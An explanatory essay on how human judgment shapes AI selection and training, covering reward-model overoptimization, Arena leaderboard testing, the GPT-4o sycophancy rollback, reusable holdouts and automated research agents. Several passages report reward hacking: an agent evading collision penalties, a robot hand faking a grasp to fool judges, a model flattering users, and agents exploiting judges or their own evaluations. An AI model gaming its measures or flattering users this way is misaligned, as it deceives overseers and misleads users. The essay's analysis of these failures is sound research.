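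*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-N selection with reinforcement learning. Both methods used a reward model, which is like the backflip robot's reward predictor but scores written answers. Human labels are expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The smaller models served as the proxy, the imperfect measure that each method tried to maximise.

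In both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy kept improving. This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. The researchers measured how far each method had moved the language model from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and fitted these curves to the gold reward:

best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

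reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β the later damage, and each method has its own values for them. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N curve to results with up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed that it predicted results with up to 60,000.

At the same distance, best-of-N had both improved and damaged the answers more than reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that distance is a poor way to compare the two methods. At the same proxy score, the two looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak in the gold reward. Selection was therefore no safer than training for a given improvement in the proxy score.

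Selection is weaker than training mainly because the number of candidates is limited. By the best-of-N formula, choosing from 60,000 candidates shifts the outputs by only about 10 nats, and each further nat requires almost three times as many candidates. Reinforcement learning can move the outputs much further because each step builds on the one before. Generating 60,000 answers to a question is feasible, but few developers could train 60,000 large systems and choose one. Kumar and Garrabrant's claim that outer-loop pressure is weaker is plausible in this sense. Someone who selects among a handful of finished systems will usually stop long before the gold reward starts to fall.

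Gao and colleagues explain their curves with a classification of four Goodhart effects:

- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the true quality plus random error, so the winner is partly lucky. If both follow a bell curve and vary equally, the true improvement averages half the measured one. This effect shrinks the gain but cannot make the true quality fall.
- **Extremal.** Optimisation leads to cases unlike those on which people based the proxy. Longer answers may be better up to a point, for example, but a reward model may go on rewarding length beyond it. The researchers think this explains most of the eventual fall.
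- **Causal.** The proxy rewards something that merely accompanies quality. Informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
- **Adversarial.** The system manipulates the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak for this and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can do it.

Collecting new human comparisons during reinforcement learning would, by their calculation, reduce the damage described by β but leave the regressional loss unchanged. The calculation assumes that the curves keep the same shape in every round.

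A newer experiment shows how the amount of human judgment limits both methods. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the true improvement is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in true quality, K is the permitted shift in nats, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot help, because the comparisons contain no further information about which answers are best.

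Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold reward followed √(ln M) almost exactly, where M is the number of comparisons, although ln M fitted nearly as well. If the square-root form is right, progress is very slow, since a 500-fold increase in M raised √(ln M) by only about 40%. The pattern was the same for best-of-N and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning, in which they gave more weight to the better-scoring answers in a fixed set of 8,192. They did not train a language model by reinforcement learning, so the agreement between the two methods is less informative than it looks.

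Selection is simpler than training in one respect, because the judge only has to rank answers correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) proves that no reward model can do better in best-of-N selection than one that ranks all answers correctly, whereas in reinforcement learning such a model can do worse than a less accurate one. When the ranking is wrong, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that more candidates make the problem worse, because they make it easier to find an answer that exploits the error.

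In these experiments, a network judged the candidates and chose a separate answer for every question. A team that chooses one checkpoint applies its few bits of selection only once, to a system that may then give millions of answers. In both cases, the option that scores highest tends to be one that the judge has overrated, but the experiments do not show how much selection between whole systems people could do before it became harmful.

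### Versions chosen by user votes

Companies also select whole language models by human votes. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to Elo ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies had tested many private versions before publishing a score for one. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main site in the period before it released Llama 4, and 43 including those on the leaderboard for models that handle images.

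Choosing one of 27 versions carries at most 4.8 bits of information. Those bits can reflect both luck in the votes and a real difference in what voters like.

To measure the effect of chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model to Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the better score benefits from the noise. If a company tested 27 identical versions with 95% margins of error of that size, the highest score would overstate the true rating by about 21 points on average.

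The size of this effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues report in one place that testing 10 versions raised the best score in their simulation by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. Arena objects that the result depends on a spread between versions that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates the exaggeration at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says the exaggeration disappears as new votes arrive. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own rules.

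New votes remove luck from a published rating, and Arena's procedure relies on this. Its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, still lets companies test several private versions, but it treats the released version's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on that version after its release.

New votes can't correct for voters who prefer the wrong thing. If people consistently favour a confident answer over a correct one, a version that wins by sounding confident will keep winning, and more votes will only make its rating more precise. In a statement on X quoted by The Decoder, Arena's operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps companies fit their models to the preferences of millions of people. That argument is reasonable where the voters' preferences are the goal, as with a pleasant writing style, but weak where votes stand in for something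 voters can't easily check, such as accuracy or safety.

In a second trial, Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, each slightly better than the other on different benchmarks. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. This gap is harder to attribute to chance, so at least part of it probably reflects what voters liked. Choosing the higher-scoring version was enough to obtain the gain, and a choice between two versions carries at most one bit of information.

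The same researchers also trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 166,000 examples each, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from Arena. They then compared each version with a rival model on 500 difficult questions from Arena users.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins on Arena questions | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
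| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on these data more than doubled the model's win rate but slightly lowered its MMLU score, so the improvement was specific to this kind of question. Because another language model judged the answers, Arena rejects the result as evidence about its own ratings, which come from people.

The two parts of the study suggest that training on human data has a larger and more specific effect than selecting on votes. But the researchers measured the two effects on different scales and didn't compare a selected version with a trained one on any measure of safety.

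### When the same approval guides training and release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), describes how it trained the model and how it decided to release it.

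The training changes included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that its changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This part of the failure came from training on human judgment.

OpenAI's release tests should have caught the model's sycophancy. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it released the model because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

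The user trial was a poor check because it measured much the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged. The expert testers used a different standard, so their unease deserved more weight than its vagueness suggested. The incident supports Kumar and Garrabrant's argument for independent audits, but it doesn't show that selection alone would have been safe. OpenAI both trained and selected on human judgment, and the fault still got through.

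A test can still be a useful check after training if the training material differs from the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments with older Claude models. Training a model on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about how Claude should act and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

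These results fit the odds calculation better than a blanket rule for or against training on a test. Training on cases like the test made a good score weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, while training on related material seems to have improved the models themselves. The separate audits could show the difference because nobody had trained on them.

### Which findings carry over to systems that know little about people

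All of these results come from systems that had learned from human text. AlphaGo Zero and GT Sophy had not, so each finding applies to systems like them only if it does not depend on knowledge of people.

Chance should affect selection in the same way whether the candidates are chatbots, Go programs or racing cars, and the amount of feedback should limit optimisation in the same way too. A few dozen verdicts from test drivers can support only a little selection. If a team keeps choosing among more and more candidates with the same few verdicts, it will mostly be selecting for luck.

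Extremal effects should carry over too, because a rule can fail in unfamiliar cases even if the system does nothing to exploit it. GT Sophy evaded its developers' collision penalties without any information about the people who wrote them. However, this happened during training, which gave it millions of chances to find gaps in the rules.

A system without a model of people can still learn to fool human judges if developers train it on human verdicts. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback and only appeared to grasp a ball. The hand had no knowledge of human psychology. Training rewarded whatever the people watching approved of, and they approved of something that looked like a grasp from their viewpoint.

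Selection could produce the same false grasp only if a candidate had already learned it. Suppose one robot in a thousand learns the trick by accident, while one in ten learns to grasp properly. If the judges cannot tell the two apart, about 1% of the robots they accept will be fakes. If no robot has learned to grasp properly, every robot they accept will be a fake. For systems that know little about people, the safety of selection therefore depends heavily on how common good candidates are, which developers can influence through the rest of training.

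Selecting on human judgment need not produce sycophancy, at least in the form it took in GPT-4o. To flatter someone, a system has to represent what they would like to hear, which a Go program cannot do. Deliberately manipulating a test also requires some representation of a tester. Selection could favour these abilities in a language model, but it could not create them in a program trained only on board positions, because no candidate would have them.

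The large gains from training on Arena data may not carry over to a self-play system either. They came from a network that had already learned language and only had to adapt to a particular kind of question. A self-play system given the same number of human verdicts would have to learn from scratch what they were about, so its behaviour might change less, or change unexpectedly.

On this evidence, selecting on human judgment is safer than training on it when there are few candidates, most of them are sound, and the judges' verdicts did not influence their design. GT Sophy's last round of tests had few candidates, but the judges had influenced their design, since the developers had spent months changing the agent in response to the same drivers' complaints. The agent could still learn what those drivers would overlook only through the changes its developers made.

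## Can the human share of selection be reduced or recorded?

People influence the outer loop by proposing candidates, choosing the score, choosing the winner, deciding when to stop, and changing the design after seeing a result. Developers can restrict these actions, or record them so that others can estimate their effect later. Most measures restrict only one or two of them. Automating the outer loop is the most ambitious measure, but it can introduce more human information than it excludes.

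### Fixing the rule in advance

The easiest measure is to write down the selection rule before training and use only formal scores. People then can't pick a winner by taste, and if the rule also sets the length of the run, they can't choose when to stop. AlphaGo Zero's evaluator worked this way, as did the selection for GT Sophy's time trials. Anyone who has the rule and the candidates can repeat the selection and check that the original choice followed the rule.

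People still choose the score and the candidates, and a fixed rule cannot catch faults that nobody foresaw, such as the aggression that drivers noticed in GT Sophy. A fixed rule therefore works much better for tasks with an exact definition of success, such as Go, than for tasks with a vague standard, such as polite racing.

### One group of settings for many tasks

A team that tunes a system separately for each task can give it information about every one. Choosing one of 32 configurations for each of 150 tasks can convey up to 750 bits, while choosing a single configuration for all of them conveys at most 5 bits. AlphaZero reused its search settings in three games, and DreamerV3 uses one configuration for more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots, 3D mazes and Minecraft.

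*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the program's three networks. The first, the world model, learns to predict the results of actions. The second estimates how good those results are, and the third chooses the actions. The second and third learn from sequences of events that the world model predicts.

Fixed settings often fail because a reward may be 1 in one game and 10,000 in another. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function

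symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 1 into 0.7 and 10,000 into 9.2. The program spaces its possible reward predictions evenly on this scale. It also divides the total rewards it expects by their typical range, unless that range is already small, so that one setting for exploration suits every task.

DreamerV3 beat PPO, a standard general-purpose method that also had fixed settings, in all eight domains, and it matched or beat most of the specialised methods. On 30 tasks in 3D environments, it did better after 100 million frames than two specialised methods did after a billion. But a method called EfficientZero did better on a version of the Atari benchmark that allows only two hours of play, though under different rules.

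Minecraft was the best test of the fixed settings because training took too long for extensive tuning, so the researchers used the defaults. All ten agents they trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, without recordings of human play. Each agent needed one graphics processor for nine days, while VPT, an earlier system that first learned from recordings of people playing, needed 720 for the same time. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) criticizes DreamerV3 for solving the diamond task only occasionally. Both statements can be true, because every agent found diamonds at some point but not in every attempt.

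Hafner and colleagues still varied some settings by benchmark. They adjusted how often the program relearned from each recorded step, and ran 16 copies of the environment at once by default, but 64 for Minecraft and one for two other benchmarks. These choices mostly reflect computing requirements and the benchmarks' own rules. In Minecraft, they also gave the program ready-made crafting actions and made blocks easier to break.

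The researchers designed DreamerV3 to work with fixed settings. They rejected several established ways of scaling rewards because they could not find settings for them that worked in every domain. Much of the human judgment therefore moved from tuning the program to designing it, and the benchmarks influenced the design. The researchers compared DreamerV3 with other methods, not with copies of it tuned for each task, so it is unclear how much such tuning would have improved its performance.

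Other users can also reintroduce separate tuning. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) takes DreamerV3 settings for one robot benchmark from another team's paper and also uses them for two more benchmarks because the tasks are similar.

### Limiting what a test reveals

To keep a design from gradually fitting the test, developers can make the test reveal less. Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, in which developers can examine the training data freely but can only query the hidden test data through a program:

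1. The developers submit a model, and the program measures its accuracy on both sets of data.
2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training accuracy. The developers learn only that the hidden result is close to it.
3. If the difference is larger, the program returns the hidden accuracy with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

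The program also adds noise to the threshold so that nobody can work out its exact value. Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points and the budget is 10. If a model scores 80% on the training data and 78% on the hidden data, the program returns 80%. If a model scores 90% and 79%, the program returns a number close to 79%, and the budget falls to 9.

Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on random data, where no model can truly do better than 50%. They had 10,000 training items, 10,000 hidden items and 10,000 meaningless attributes, and built a model from 500 attributes that seemed to predict the labels in both sets. The model scored over 63% on an ordinary hidden test. The reusable holdout's estimates were off by at most about 4 points. When 20 of the attributes were related to the labels, the procedure still found a good model.

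However, the experiment used a lower threshold and less noise than the mathematical guarantee requires. The published theorem would require about 70 million hidden items to keep 1,000 answers within 5 points of the truth, with a budget of 10 and 95% confidence. The researchers say the theorem's values are not meant for direct use. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of overfitted ideas the method can handle grows only with the square of the number of hidden items.

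The Ladder algorithm is simpler and suits public competitions. As *The Ladder* describes it, the organiser publishes a new score only if a submission beats the best published score by more than a fixed step, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise the participant sees the old best score again. With a step of 1 percentage point, four submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Error on hidden data | Score the participant sees |
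|---|---|---|
| First | 30.2% | 30% |
| Second | 29.4% | 30% |
| Third | 28.7% | 29% |
| Fourth | 28.3% | 29% |

The second and fourth submissions were slightly better than the ones before them, but their makers learn only that they were not clear improvements. After t submissions with step size η, the answers can contain at most

(1/η + 2) × log₂(4t/η) bits

The limit is about 1,900 bits for 1,000 submissions and a step of 1 point. A million submissions raise it only to about 2,900 bits. An ordinary leaderboard that published 1,000 scores to five decimal places could reveal about 16,600 bits.

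A second version of the algorithm sets the step automatically, using a statistical test of whether the new submission is really better. Its inventors attacked it with a majority vote of random guesses. An ordinary leaderboard greatly overrated the result, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from the luckiest single guess. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition to predict photo quality. The ranking hardly changed, so participants in that competition would have lost little by seeing fewer scores.

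The protection weakens if one participant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the hidden data must then grow in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that enters 27 private versions under different names could therefore learn much more than one that enters them all under a single name.

Developers could apply the same idea to human verdicts by having test drivers speak up only when a version was clearly better than the last one they had approved. But revealing less would make it harder for developers to repair faults. Under this rule, GT Sophy's developers would never have heard the complaint about aggressive driving.

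### Reserving audits and counting their use

A reserved audit is a test that developers keep out of every design decision. It gives better evidence than a test that has already shaped the system, but it loses some of that advantage once developers use a failure to guide repairs. They then need new test items or new judges, which may be expensive.

If an audit has to be reused, counting its possible histories of answers shows how much protection remains. Dwork and colleagues describe an audit that returns only pass or fail and limits both the number of questions and the number of failures. With 20 questions and at most two failures, there are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 possible histories. Suppose an unused audit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing a faulty version by luck. After those 20 answers, the chance is at most 211 in 10,000, or about 2%. Without a limit on failures, there would be about a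 million possible histories, and the calculation would guarantee nothing.

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, selected image generators by one score and kept the standard score for the final report. The standard score uses a network trained on ImageNet photographs to measure how recognisable and varied the generated images are. The selection score was similar but came from a different network. Their new method raised the selection score from 6.39 to 6.80 and the standard score from 6.45 to 6.89, so the improvement did not depend on quirks of the network used for selection.

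But both scoring networks were trained on human-labelled photographs, so an error the labellers shared could have affected both scores. A reserved audit, like new votes on Arena, can't correct an error that all the judges share.

### Logging every trial

A log makes the amount of human selection easier to estimate, though it doesn't prevent any human action. If it lists every candidate, including the discarded ones, readers can use the number of candidates to calculate an upper limit on the information in the final choice. If it also records the scores that people saw along the way, readers can add up the maximum information each score could have conveyed. Readers can't do either calculation if a report mentions only the winner.

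Storing this information usually takes few resources compared with training, and automated projects already do it. The agent in *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which designs prediction models that are easy to interpret, records each model's name, basic idea and scores in a spreadsheet file. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes records that also include code changes and crashed runs. Jaderberg and colleagues drew a family tree of every network in a training run, showing which ones had copied which.

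People's thoughts are harder to record. A researcher may reject an idea before running it, or notice something in a graph and change the design a week later. Neither appears in a list of experiments. A useful log would also record who saw which results before each change and why they made it, but people might forget or misremember their reasons.

### Letting a population tune itself

Automation can replace people at several points at once. Population-based training, the method that Jaderberg and colleagues introduced, tunes settings while the networks are still learning:

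1. A group of networks trains in parallel, each with its own settings.
2. At regular intervals, the program scores every network.
3. A network that is doing badly copies the parameters and settings of a better one. In one version, networks in the bottom fifth copy from the top fifth.
4. The program changes the copied settings at random, for example multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

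With population based training, nobody has to propose each new value, choose which networks to keep or plan how the settings should change over time. Using 40 networks, the method averaged 106% of human performance on 15 levels of a 3D game environment, compared with 93% for a random search of the same size. On four Atari games, it averaged 181%, compared with 147% for random search. Selection within each game used the game's own rewards, so the human scores were used only to report the results.

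A drawback of population-based training is that many networks have to train at once. Groups of ten or fewer gave less reliable results, while 20 to 40 were usually enough. The method also favours settings that bring the quickest improvement. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) explains that people often keep the learning rate high for much of training because this gives better results later, and that population-based training can produce a worse network than a good schedule set by hand.

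People still decided which settings the program could change, what their starting values were and what score to use. The score can carry a lot of information from people. In a translation experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues trained 32 networks for 400,000 steps and compared each with a randomly chosen rival every 2,000 steps, scoring them by how closely their translations matched those of human translators. The run therefore involved about 6,400 yes-or-no decisions, which could carry up to 6,400 bits from the human translations. No team of people would make that many decisions by hand, so automating selection reduced the work people did but increased the amount of information that could pass through the score.

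### Learning the learning rule

A more radical approach is to let a program discover the rule by which other programs learn. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a web page about their Nature paper *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explains how they did this at Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, researchers write an equation that determines how an agent's parameters change after it receives rewards. Here a neural network, the meta-network, replaces that equation.

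The meta-network starts with random parameters, so at first it gives the agents useless instructions. Hundreds of agents learn from it in different environments. The program measures how well they perform, calculates what small change to the meta-network would have improved their results, and makes that change. The agents also learn to make predictions whose meaning nobody has specified, and the meta-network can discover which ones are useful. Some of these predictions turned out to anticipate large rewards.

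The team discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, then tested it on two other groups of game environments. It then added those environments to the Atari games to discover a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on three games not used to discover either rule. The rules were better than or competitive with the best human-designed methods on several benchmarks, and discovery worked better with more varied environments. The team also made every part of the process exactly repeatable, so others could in principle rerun it with one choice changed.

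The method automates a task that researchers used to do by trial and error, but it gives more influence to the people who choose the environments. When Bellemare and colleagues tuned their programs on five Atari games, only a few settings carried over to other games. With Disco57, a whole network of learned parameters carries over, so the choice of Atari games can affect much more of how later agents learn. Most of the information in those parameters is presumably about games in general.

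### When the designer has read human text

By 2026, many projects had given the outer loop to language models that write code. In *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), an agent changes the training code of a small language model and receives a reward based on how well the trained model predicts unseen text. The agent beat human experts on a benchmark limited to one graphics processor. The agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents* improved all three training recipes they started from. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes agents, based on Anthropic's Claude models, that wrote, changed and ran training code in more than 220 experiments.

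These agents can make changes that population-based training can't, such as inventing a new component, but their searches can still be narrow. *Pro² Agent* (2026) argues that existing research agents mostly alternate between changing code and testing it, and may keep making sensible small changes to an approach that was wrong from the start.

Language models also bring human knowledge into the candidates before any selection takes place, because what they write depends on what they learned from human text. Choosing the best of 220 designs conveys at most 7.8 bits of information. But if the winning design includes ten code changes of 500 characters each, those changes could contain about 5,000 bits, assuming one bit per character.

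Human judgment can also influence systems that learn without human data. According to *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, a summary on the DAIR.AI course site, Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on language models, to design new learning algorithms for games with hidden information. A program might use such an algorithm without training on any human games, but a language model trained on a great deal of text about games would have helped design the algorithm.

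Most of what enters this way is probably technical knowledge about how to train networks. But developers can't assume this if the agent also writes rewards, penalties or tests. A language model asked to design a racing agent could add a penalty for ramming even if nobody mentioned driving etiquette, because its training text includes drivers' objections to ramming. Researchers could measure the effect by repeating a search with a designer that has never learned from human text, such as a program that makes random changes, and comparing how the finished agents behave.

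Using a language model as the judge would increase human influence further. People can judge a racing agent only a few times a day, which limits how much they can select for their own approval. A language model that imitates their verdicts could give thousands overnight. That would remove much of what makes selection weaker than training, and developers might end up choosing versions of the agent that exploit the judge's mistakes, even without training on its verdicts.

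### What people still decide

In all of these projects, people choose the tasks and the final score. In *Agentic-imodels*, the developers wrote the agent's two evaluations, gave it a starting file, told it to explore new ideas and let it run until someone stopped it. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents*, a separate evaluator controls the results, so the agents cannot improve their scores by changing how they are measured. *EvoTrainer* (2026) gives the program more control by letting it revise the diagnostic tools it uses to interpret training attempts and decide what to change next. It becomes more important for people to protect the final score when a program can rewrite more of the evaluation.

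People also select when they decide which results to publish or release. If ten teams run automated searches and only the most impressive system becomes public, that choice can carry up to 3.3 bits, which would not appear in any one team's log. To count those bits, an outsider would need to know about the nine unpublished projects.
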